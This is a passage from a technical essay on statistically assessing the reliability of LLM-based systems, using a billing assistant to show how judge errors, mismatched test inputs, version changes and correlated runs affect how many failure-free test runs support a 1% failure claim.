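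There is little direct evidence on how common shared errors are. Fiedler's table allows a rough check, since Gemma 4 judged answers by its older relative Gemma 3. Gemma 4 caught fewer of Gemma 3's wrong answers than of Qwen's in three of four subjects. But the unrelated Mistral Large also caught fewer of Gemma 3's, in all four subjects and usually by a larger margin, so Gemma 3's mistakes may have been harder to spot. The experiment was not designed to answer this question, and it doesn't rule out shared errors in other pairs of models.

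### What human audit can repair

People can remove false alarms with little work, because they only have to read what the judge flagged. Measuring the sensitivity is harder because failures are rare. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of conversations produces about 100 failures in 20,000, so the company will normally have to write failures for the audit or take them from debug testing. The resulting value of *s* is right for real use only if the judge detects those failures at the same rate as the ones customers encounter. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that the length or style of an answer can make it false.

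To find kinds of failure nobody anticipated, reviewers must read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed. For 95% confidence that at most 1% of these contain a serious failure, they must read 299 and find none. The original test would have required the same amount of reading without an LLM judge, so for a 1% claim the judge saves no reading unless the company is willing to assume something about what the judge misses.

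Human reviewers make mistakes too. Zhao cites a study in which people missed some of LLMs' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. If reviewers catch 90% of serious failures, even a test judged entirely by humans needs 332 clean runs. A reviewer who sees only the conversation and the retrieved passages will also miss the outdated late fee. To catch it, she has to look up the current tariff and recalculate the bill, which takes longer than reading the conversation.

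## Whether test inputs and versions match actual use

The reliability claim is about customers' conversations, so the test conversations have to resemble them. If they don't, the claim can be wrong even when the judge is right about every test conversation. This requirement is the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption, under which every run has the same probability of failing, equal to the pfd in actual use.

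### What "identically distributed" requires

An LLM-based system can meet this assumption even though customers ask different things and the search step fetches different documents each time, as long as every run draws a fresh request and its context from one stable operational profile. The billing assistant then has a 0.89% chance of failure on every run.

The company can also fix the mix in advance, for example with 209 invoice questions, 75 disputes and 15 contract changes among its 299 runs. The runs then have unequal failure probabilities, but 299 are still enough, because quotas that match actual use never make a test easier to pass than random draws do. This assistant would pass 6.4% of the time with the quotas and 6.9% with random draws.

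The assumption does break if testers pick the questions by hand, if customers start asking for different things, or if the company changes the model, prompt or index after the test. (Runs that share documents or memory can also be correlated, which is a separate problem.)

### A clean record made mostly of easy questions

Suppose 10% of customers' questions are difficult, and the company makes 300 clean runs in that proportion, 270 on routine questions and 30 on difficult ones. Together they support a 95% bound of 0.99% on the pfd. Taken separately, the routine runs support a bound of 1.1% on the failure rate for routine questions, and the difficult runs support only 9.5% for difficult ones. If difficult questions then become more common, the same 300 runs support much less:

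| Share of difficult questions in use | 95% bound on the pfd |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99% |
| 20% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 8.6% |

In the worst case, the assistant never fails on routine questions but fails on 9.5% of difficult ones, which would still give it a 5% chance of producing the clean record. The assistant may be much better than that, but 30 runs aren't enough to show it.

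Adding the separate bounds, weighted by the mix, would be too pessimistic. With the original mix, 90% of 1.1% plus 10% of 9.5% is 1.9%, about twice the proper bound. An assistant with both failure rates at their upper bounds would have only a 0.25% chance of 300 clean runs.

### How far a change in the mix can raise the failure probability

A simple rule covers any change in the mix. If no demand becomes more than *w* times as frequent as it was in the test profile, the failure probability rises at most *w*-fold:

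$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}}=\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,q(x)\ \le\ w\sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,q(x)=w\cdot\text{pfd}_{\text{test}}.$$

The rule concerns the true pfd, so it works for any bound on it, whether or not testing produced failures. To keep the 1% claim when some demands may become twice as frequent, the company must show a bound of 0.5% under the test profile, which takes 598 clean runs. A threefold increase requires 898 runs, and a sixfold increase requires 1,796.

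The actual rise is usually smaller. The tariff reform tripled the share of contract changes, but the pfd rose from 0.89% to 1.87%, a factor of 2.1, because other requests also cause some of the failures. But *w* has to cover individual demands as well as groups. For example, contract changes could keep their 5% share while the most intricate ones became four times as common.

*w* is infinite for any kind of request absent from the test profile. The company can only set an upper limit on how common such requests are and assume that they all fail. If they make up at most 0.5% of conversations, the failure rate in the remaining conversations must be bounded at about 0.5%, which takes 595 clean runs. If they may make up 1% or more, the old tests can't support the 1% claim.

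A mismatch between test inputs and actual use affects conservative Bayesian inference more. A company that is 50% confident in a pfd of at most 0.1% under the test profile needs 326 clean runs to support the 1% claim, or 734 if *w* may be 2. If it is 50% confident only in a pfd of at most 0.5%, no number of runs is enough when *w* may be 2, because it then has to show that same 0.5% bound under the test profile.

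A blanket factor is expensive if the company knows which group might grow. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived a sharper bound in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They consider every combination of group failure rates that would produce the clean record with at least 5% probability, and take the one with the highest pfd under the new profile. If group *i* has $n_i$ clean runs and a share $p_i$ of use, the 95% bound is at most

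$$\ln 20\cdot\max_i\frac{p_i}{n_i}\ \approx\ 3\cdot\max_i\frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

The group with the fewest runs relative to its share of use therefore sets the bound. In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five groups in proportion to use and support a bound of 0.1%. One group accounts for 0.2% of demands and has only six tests. If its share rises by ten percentage points, the bound rises to 5.1% by this formula, or 4.0% by exact calculation. With 300 extra tests of that group, a ten-point rise in any group's share leaves the bound at about 0.23% or lower. With 300 extra tests of each of the five groups, the 0.1% bound still holds after any such rise.

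For the billing assistant, 210 invoice questions, 75 disputes and 15 contract changes support the 1% claim at today's mix. If contract changes replace some invoice questions and grow to 15% of use, adding 30 contract changes keeps the claim supported with 330 runs in all, whereas the blanket factor of three required 898. If the company cannot predict how the mix will change, 299 failure-free runs in each group, 897 in all, support the claim for any mix of the three, provided the questions within each group stay the same.

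Including too many difficult questions in the test can weaken the reliability claim. Suppose half of the 300 runs use difficult questions, but only 10% of questions in actual use are difficult. The bound rises from 0.99% to 1.8% because routine questions now have too few runs for their share of use. It returns to 0.99% if the company can argue that the assistant fails on difficult questions at least as often as on routine ones. That is plausible if "difficult" means difficult for this assistant, but less so if it means difficult for staff.

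### HIP-LLM: related task groups and uncertain priors

Bishop and Povyakalo assume nothing about how one group's failure rate relates to another's. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, uses results from one group to update beliefs about similar groups. It divides an LLM's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It assumes that the success rates of a domain's subdomains come from the same beta distribution, whose mean and spread are unknown. Good results in one subdomain therefore raise the expected success rate in the domain's other subdomains, especially those with few tests. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another.

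The operational profile comes in as two sets of weights. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the success rate in subdomain *j* of domain *i*, the success rates for the domain and for the whole LLM are

$$p_i=\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij},\qquad p_L=\sum_i W_i\,p_i,$$

where $\Omega_{ij}$ is the subdomain's share of use within its domain and $W_i$ is the domain's share of all use.

The assessor specifies priors for the unknown mean and spread by giving ranges for their parameters. Suppose she expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, about as firmly as if she had seen 30 to 100 results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest letting the first parameter for the mean vary from 8 to 18 and the second from 2 to 4. These ranges also allow an expected rate of 67%, from the pair 8 and 4, so they allow for more doubt than she stated. The method then produces an envelope of the lowest and highest posterior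 probabilities that the success rate is below each possible value.

How far the envelopes move with the assumed mix depends on the model. GPT-4o's 90.9% was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and its 55.2% was on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Weighting these raw scores by the three mixes in the experiment gives:

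| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples between the first and last rows, while Claude's rises by about half. If a system does about equally well in every group, estimating its reliability doesn't require an accurate profile.

None of these mixes describes real users. The researchers simulated the profiles by treating each benchmark as a sample of use and, by default, weighting it by its number of questions. They say this does not solve the problem of obtaining a profile. GPT-4o's low score is also somewhat suspect, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same questions. The scores and weights in the paper imply an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o, but the text reports rates between 80% and 87% for all four tested models. The table above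 illustrates the arithmetic, but I would not use it to choose a model.

Sharing evidence between groups can also mislead when failures are rare. The assistant's failure-free runs on invoice questions would lower the estimated failure rate for contract changes, where it has only 15 runs and actually fails 50 times as often. The assessor can prevent this by making contract changes a separate domain, but only if she already suspects the difference.

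### Wording and retrieved passages

Even within a narrow group such as "contract change in the middle of a month", customers phrase the request differently, and the search step may return different passages. Zhao describes this variation with a second distribution, which gives the frequency of each concrete version of a demand. Local probabilistic robustness is the probability that the system succeeds across these versions. It matters whenever testers use one standard version in place of the real variety.

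Suppose 80% of customers write full sentences and 20% write fragments such as "bill wrong again??". The assistant fails 0.2% of the time on full sentences and 5% of the time on fragments, so its overall pfd is 1.16% and the claim is false. It has a 55% chance of passing all 299 runs if testers rewrite every message in full sentences, but only a 3% chance if they use the original messages.

Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That result comes from an old model and from prompts that contained a few worked examples, and it does not measure how often customers would encounter a bad format. In a deployed assistant, the company chooses most of the format, so a new prompt template is a new version of the assistant, and only the customer's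 own words belong to the profile.

Testers often paste the correct policy passage into the prompt because it makes judging easier, and so leave retrieval out of the test by accident. Suppose the search step misses that passage in 4% of real conversations, and the assistant fails in 20% of those conversations and 0.3% of the rest. The pfd is 1.09%, but the test measures 0.3%. The runs have to use the live search step, including any irrelevant passages it returns, in their original order.

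The length of the context should also match actual use, so if customers' conversations carry over earlier messages, the test conversations should too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cleared the context between tasks in their main experiments, and they limit HIP-LLM to that kind of use. They also put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session, where the history grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then checked how their envelopes would move if accuracy were 94% or 94.5% instead of 91.5%. Those accuracies were settings in a sensitivity analysis, so they are not good evidence of how a long history affects an assistant.

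A company could try to measure the effect of each factor, such as the order of the passages, but when failures are rare this takes many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one ordering doubles the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, it needs about 4,700 conversations with each ordering. The company can support its claim without knowing these effects, as long as the factors vary in the tests as they do in use. Recorded customer requests run through the complete assistant come closest to that. Zhao warns that such records have gaps, because some important groups are small and privacy rules limit what a company may keep. A company's first assistant has no records of its own, and people may write differently to a machine than they did to staff.

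### What a new version inherits from the old one

Suppose the company replaces version 7 of the assistant with version 8, believing the new version is at least as good. Regulators in some fields accept such arguments. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined how much such a belief supports a claim about the new version's reliability.

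Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that version 8's pfd is no higher than version 7's, and let *t* be her confidence that version 7's pfd is at most *e*. Both statements are true with probability at least *c* + *t* − 1, and if both are true, version 8's pfd is also at most *e*. She can't assume more than that, because her two doubts may concern different circumstances. Littlewood and colleagues use this to limit the chance that the next demand fails. For the company's claim, the sum *c* + *t* − 1 takes the place of the prior confidence in the earlier formula. If the company is 95% confident that version 7 failed in at most 0.5% of conversations, version 8 needs the following numbers of clean runs to support the 1% claim with 95% confidence:

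| Confidence that version 8 is no worse | Confidence inherited by version 8 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 39 |
| 90% | 85% | 241 |
| 70% | 65% | 462 |
| 50% | 45% | 625 |

Clean runs can raise confidence in a new version only if the inherited confidence concerns a failure rate below the bound. Suppose the company has learned from 585 clean runs and its prior belief only that version 7 met the 1% bound with 95% confidence. With *c* at 90%, version 8 starts at 85% confidence and stays there however many clean runs follow. Littlewood and colleagues found the same kind of floor in their calculations.

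They also warn that using the posterior for the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. For the assistant whose pfd was equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%, 100 clean runs gave 93% confidence in the 1% bound. Now suppose version 8 has a pfd of 0.5% in the good case and 1.1% in the bad case. It is never worse than version 7, but the same 100 clean runs give only 65% confidence, because a pfd of 1.1% still misses the bound but is much harder to detect than one of 3%.

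### Whether "no worse" is defensible

The strength of the belief depends on the kind of change. Littlewood and colleagues think an added safety check can justify strong confidence, though not certainty, since the check could introduce a design fault. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a conservative value. The billing company could make a good case for strong confidence if it adds a filter that only hands doubtful conversations to staff, provided a hand-over does not count as a serious failure.

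A new model is much harder to defend. Providers usually present it as better, but even if new models are better on average, a particular one may be worse than the model it replaces. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) consider an assessor who knows that systems of a newer type are usually safer than those of an older type. The better the record of a particular old system, the more likely it is that this system is an exception and that its replacement will be worse. In their earlier probability models, a growing record of safe operation by the old system could eventually lower the worst-case confidence in the new one. A company that has spent months adapting its prompt to one model is in a similar position when it switches to another.

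The problem disappears if the assessor can say that the new system is no worse than the old one with probability *c*, whatever the old one's failure probability. Even then, an unlimited number of clean runs of the old system gives a starting confidence of only *c* in the new one. With *c* at 90% and *e* at 0.5%, version 8 would still need 149 clean runs.

The available evidence gives little support for a high *c* after a change of model. In the HIP-LLM experiments, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two of the four benchmarks. Zhao also cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The company could check which of its own past updates were improvements, but it would need thousands of conversations with each version. Running the 299 or 585 conversations again normally takes less work than defending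 the belief, unless an expert has to read each one.

An updated search index is a better candidate for reusing old results, and the company can check much of the argument directly by running the old test requests through the new index and comparing the retrieved passages. If 97% of requests retrieve the same passages in the same order, the assistant receives exactly the same prompts for those requests, so about 290 of the 299 clean runs still count and the company has to replace only the other nine. With 30 new runs on affected requests, the 1% claim holds even if the update affects up to 10% of customers' requests. This works only if the correct answers are also unchanged. If the company raises its late fee and forgets to update the document, the prompts stay the same but the old answers become wrong.

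The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that people believe is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, where this belief turned out to be false. A company that deploys its billing assistant in a second country relies on a similar belief.

### When to test again

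Zhao recommends that a reliability claim name the versions and conditions it covers, a review date, and the changes that require an earlier reassessment. Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Model, system prompt, decoding settings | Repeat the whole test |
| Filters, caching, request routing | Repeat the whole test unless it can show which conversations are unaffected |
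| Search index or policy documents | Compare retrieved passages and correct answers, then retest the affected requests |
| Mix of requests | Recalculate the bound and add runs for groups that have grown |
| New kind of request | Test it before relying on the claim for it |
| Judge or definition of failure | Judge the saved conversations again |

Changes in the mix are the easiest to monitor, because the company can see what customers ask without knowing whether the assistant failed. With the 330-run test, contract changes can grow to 15% of conversations before the bound exceeds 1%. A sample of 1,000 conversations measures a share of that size to within about two percentage points, so checking a sample each week would give reasonable warning. The company should begin the extra runs when the share is still somewhat below 15%, because they take time.

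The provider of a hosted model may change it without notice. If the provider offers a fixed version, the company should use it and retest when that version is withdrawn. Otherwise, the company can send the same requests every day and look for changes in the answers. A change in style or length suggests that customers are no longer using the tested version, though it does not prove that the failure rate has risen.

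## When outcomes of LLM runs are correlated

Even with representative inputs and a perfect judge, the 299-run test works only if the runs are independent, meaning that once the failure probability is known, one run's outcome gives no information about another's. Suppose the company runs 30 requests ten times each and sees no serious failure. It has 300 clean runs, one more than the 1% claim requires. But an assistant that handles a request well once will probably handle it well again, so the nine repeats of each request add much less evidence than nine new requests would.

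### What runs can share

Testers often rely on a reset, which clears the conversation so that the next run starts afresh. This removes only some kinds of correlation:

| Runs that may be correlated | What they share | Does a reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | The request, with whatever makes it easy or hard | No, only a new request does |
| Prompts made from one template | The structure of the problem | No, only a new template does |
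| Questions that retrieve one faulty document | The document's mistake | No |
| Turns in one conversation | Earlier messages, including mistakes | Yes |
| Runs of an agent with memory | Notes saved from earlier conversations | Only if it also restores the memory |
| Runs under the same serving conditions | Cached answers, servers, index updates, outages | No |

Runs can be independent even when they retrieve the same document. Suppose 2% of customers' questions retrieve an outdated page about late fees. If every run uses a freshly drawn request, about six of the 299 runs will retrieve that page. The runs are still independent, and any failures the page causes belong in the estimate. Runs become dependent if testers instead pick ten policy pages and write 30 questions about each. If those ten pages are good, all 300 runs may succeed even though other pages contain mistakes.

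Correlation between turns in the same conversation is not a problem if the company counts each conversation as one run, so sixty conversations of five turns each count as 60 runs rather than 300. Memory carried over between runs can also correlate their outcomes. Testers could clear it before each run, but an assistant with an empty memory may behave differently from the one customers use. They can instead start each run from a separate copy of a memory sampled from actual use.

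Runs made under the same serving conditions can fail together, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the search service malfunctions on 2% of days, and half of the conversations on those days fail. This adds one percentage point to the pfd, but a company that makes all its runs on one day has a 98% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of including at least one bad day, the runs would have to cover 149 days. A cache can cause even stronger correlation, since ten identical requests may return one answer and nine copies of it. Zhao recommends recording conversation boundaries, the order of runs, resets and the state of the service, so that an analyst can later see which runs belong together.

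### The effective number of runs

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *v* be the variance of one score. Let *r* be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. The number of failures in *m* runs of one prompt then has variance

$$mv + m(m-1)\,rv = mv\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The first term comes from the individual runs and the second from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Independent runs would have only the first term, so correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on sampling. Dividing the total number of runs *n* by it gives the effective number of runs:

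$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

If *r* is 0.5, 30 prompts run ten times each are equivalent to 300/5.5, or about 55, independent runs. More repeats add little, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *r*, which is 60 here. The same limit applies when a judge rates one answer repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the model with the least correlated ratings were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and more ratings could not have raised that to two.

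The correlation depends on how failures are spread across requests. With *q*(*x*) again standing for the probability of failure on request *x*,

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[q(x)]}{\text{pfd}\,(1-\text{pfd})}.$$

For the assistant with a pfd of 0.89%, *r* is only 0.05 if every contract change fails in 10% of attempts and requests within each of the other groups also share the same failure probability. The 300 runs then count as about 206 independent runs. If instead one contract change in ten always fails and the rest never do, and each request in the other groups also either always or never fails, the pfd is still 0.89% but *r* is 1, and the 300 runs count as only 30.

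Suppose a company runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If every prompt either always passes or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. Treating the 300 runs as independent would give a bound of 1%.

For values of *r* between these extremes, the effective number is an approximation, because it matches the variance but not the chance of a clean record. Kaur calls it a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt's failure probability comes from a beta distribution. With *r* at 0.5, the 55 effective runs give a bound of 5.3%, while the beta-binomial gives 3.4%. The 3.4% figure depends on the assumed beta shape. If about 9.5% of requests fail in roughly half of their runs and the rest never fail, the correlation is also 0.5, but the pfd is 5% and 30 requests have a 5% chance of producing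 a clean record.

The company can't estimate *r* from a clean record, because all the scores are zero. If some requests fail, it can rerun each one once. When failures are rare, the share that fail again is approximately *r*. This estimate is rough if there are only a handful of failures, and with none, the company can safely count only the number of different prompts.

### Clustered standard errors and measured correlations

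Current practice in LLM evaluation goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, in which Miller took clustered standard errors from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the average score from every score, adds up the differences within each group of related questions, and squares each group's total:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the score on question *i* in group *c*. If scores within a group are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel. If they rise and fall together, they add up and the standard error grows.

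On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent.

Several later studies measured the correlations. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems from LeetCode. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their systems 64 times per question on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires information from several documents. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran each prompt 20 times to examine whom search-grounded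 models name in their answers. Qiu measured the correlation between outcomes on problems made from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Evaluation | Correlation *r* | Actual number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, median model | 0.74 | 495 runs | 124 |
| GAIA level 1, GPT-4o with search | 0.56 | 3,392 runs | 93 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o with search | 0.30 | 1,664 runs | 83 |
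| FRAMES, GPT-5 with search | 0.50 | 3,200 runs | 99 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 0.26 | 2,400 runs | 407 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates with 10 variants each | 0.74 | 100 problems | 13 |

On GAIA level 1, GPT-4o answered 22.7% of questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating the 3,392 runs as independent would narrow this interval to 21.3%–24.1%. In the LeetCode experiment, proper intervals for performance on new problems were about twice as wide as pooled ones, and 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

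Problems that share a template can make confidence intervals as unreliable as repeats do. When Qiu drew 100 problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. A shared source sometimes has less effect. For coding tasks from the same software repository, the median correlation was only 0.034, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

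None of these values applies directly to the billing assistant. The systems in the table failed on a large share of tasks, and rare serious failures may be more or less repeatable than ordinary wrong answers. Clustered standard errors don't solve the company's problem either, because they are exactly zero when no run has failed. They are also unreliable with few groups. With tasks from a single repository, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories produced intervals that never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate pilot data, which restored coverage on these concentrated designs to 93–98% for single-attempt success rates.

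### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of one). At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. In practice they often differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the differences to rounding. Adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits of the sum, and a server may change the order depending on which other requests it processes at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

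The calculation can be repeatable for a fixed batch of requests, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but a customer does not control the batch. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab developed calculations that do not depend on the batch, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt them. Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1.

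Small differences between runs of an agent can grow over its many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two sets of agent software on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a recommended temperature, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any combination, and attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

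These ranges still understate the uncertainty about new tasks, because every run used the same 500 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls Miller's two sources of variation prediction noise (between answers to one question) and data noise (from the choice of questions). One agent in the SWE-bench experiment solved 34.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run used 500 freshly drawn tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points.

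*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets the questions where that chance was above 50% right and the others wrong. The variation between repeats disappears, but the variance between questions triples. Wang found a similar tradeoff on a test of code understanding, where variation between questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and variation between repeats dominated at 0.8, with about the same total.

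### What repeats are good for

With *k* different prompts and *n* runs in total, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$v\left[\frac{r}{k}+\frac{1-r}{n}\right].$$

Repeating a request reduces only the second term, while adding new requests reduces both. If a new request costs no more than a repeat, the company should run every request once. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same rule. In their example of 400 runs, testing 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 questions 40 times each.

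Repeats become worthwhile when new requests are expensive, for example because someone has to create a customer account and work out the correct bill. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per prompt, which in the notation used here is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of preparing a prompt}}{\text{cost of one run}}}.$$

Suppose preparing a request costs $5, each run costs ten cents, and *r* is 0.5. The best number of runs per request is then about seven. A budget of $1,000 covers 175 requests with seven runs each, which are worth about 306 independent runs. Running each request once would give 196 independent runs. If *r* is actually 1, the repeats add no information, and the company has tested 21 fewer requests than it could have. If the company must also pay an expert $5 to read each run, the best number falls to one.

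On the LeetCode problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues see estimating *r* as a better reason to run each problem two or three times. Repeats also show whether a system fails a problem every time or only sometimes, which helps with fixing it. The agent that solved 34.4% of coding tasks solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Retrying would help a programmer who can test the result, but a customer who receives a wrong but plausible bill may have no reason to ask again.

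Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions on the same requests. Requests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between requests cancels. In Wang's comparisons of models, most of the remaining variation was usually prediction noise, which averaging over repeats reduces. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

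Repeated runs also help if the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks, such as a company's regression tests. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a limit of 1,100 runs. Its method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses disagreements within these pairs to estimate how far the remaining planned runs could move the score. This gave narrower intervals on average than choosing runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals cover only the planned runs of those tasks, so they can't support a claim about new requests.

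*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian method for estimating the average success rate on a fixed set of questions. By default it uses a uniform prior for each question, which suits the mathematics contests studied in the paper but not rare failures. If 30 requests are each run ten times without a failure, the method estimates a failure rate of 8.3%, because each request contributes (0 + 1)/(10 + 2). The estimate would fall below 1% only after 99 clean runs of every request.

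### Dependence within a long conversation

The effective-number formula assumes that the analyst knows which runs belong together and that runs in different groups are independent. In a long session, an early mistake might instead affect the next few tasks and then fade. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, model this with a hidden Markov model. The session is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one. (The simpler Klotz model makes the next outcome depend directly on the last outcome.)

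The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the reading tests BoolQ and RACE-H and the programming tests DS-1000 and MBPP. Each model answered all the reading questions in one conversation and all the programming tasks in another, with the full history in its context. They then compared the hidden Markov model with HIP-LLM, which treats outcomes as independent.

To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70% of each session and calculated the logarithm of the probability it gave to the remaining outcomes. Higher scores are better. With a single state, outcomes are independent, and the table gives the change in score from using more states:

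| Session | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reading | +0.199 | +0.212 | +0.215 |
| Claude, programming | −1.581 | −1.508 | −1.411 |
| GPT-5.2, reading | −0.171 | −0.176 | −0.166 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | +0.229 | +0.270 | +0.292 |

A single state was best for Claude's programming session and GPT-5.2's reading session. For the other two sessions, the researchers chose three states because a fourth added little. In Claude's reading session, the three states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the estimated transition probabilities imply that they would last about 45, 21 and 16 tasks on average. The three-state model gave a wider range of plausible reliabilities for this session than HIP-LLM did. The researchers conclude that assuming outcomes are independent may produce overconfident claims.

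The evidence of dependence in these sessions is weak. Moving from one state to three raised the score for Claude's reading by 0.21, meaning the model gave the held-out outcomes a probability only 24% higher. For GPT-5.2's programming, the figure is 31%. The method can detect strong dependence. On simulated data with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model scored 20.9 higher than HIP-LLM, a factor of more than a billion in probability, though apparently on a longer sequence.

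The researchers also reordered Claude's recorded outcomes and fitted the model again, keeping three states for reading:

| Order of reading outcomes | Estimated reliability | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 21.8 points |
| Blocks shuffled | 89.5% | 20.5 points |
| Fully shuffled | 88.9% | 22.8 points |

A full shuffle removes any dependence between neighbouring tasks, so the reading interval should have narrowed if that dependence had made it wide, but it widened slightly. For programming, where the model had one state, the order made almost no difference. In the simulation with independent data, the three-state model gave an interval of 14.6 points, compared with 2.6 for HIP-LLM. Much of the extra width in the reading interval therefore seems to come from estimating three states instead of one.

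These sessions differed from natural ones because real users don't work through one benchmark and then another, and they change what they ask when an answer is poor. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say it gives no direct evidence about the effect of accumulated context in real use. They also did not run the same tasks in fresh conversations, which would have shown whether the long history changed the success rate.

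If each customer conversation starts afresh, the billing company can avoid this kind of dependence by starting each test conversation afresh too. Otherwise, it should test many separate sessions of realistic length, because one session with 300 linked conversations may provide little more evidence than a single run.

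## How conservative inference handles doubt about independence

An assessor often thinks her runs are probably independent but isn't sure, and a record with no failures cannot show whether they are. Conservative Bayesian inference lets her state how much she doubts independence, then finds the least favourable correlation consistent with that doubt.

### The Klotz model

The calculation needs a model in which independence is one possibility among several. Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, provided a simple one and applied it to rainfall. Its two parameters are *x*, the probability that a run fails (the pfd), and *L*, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure.

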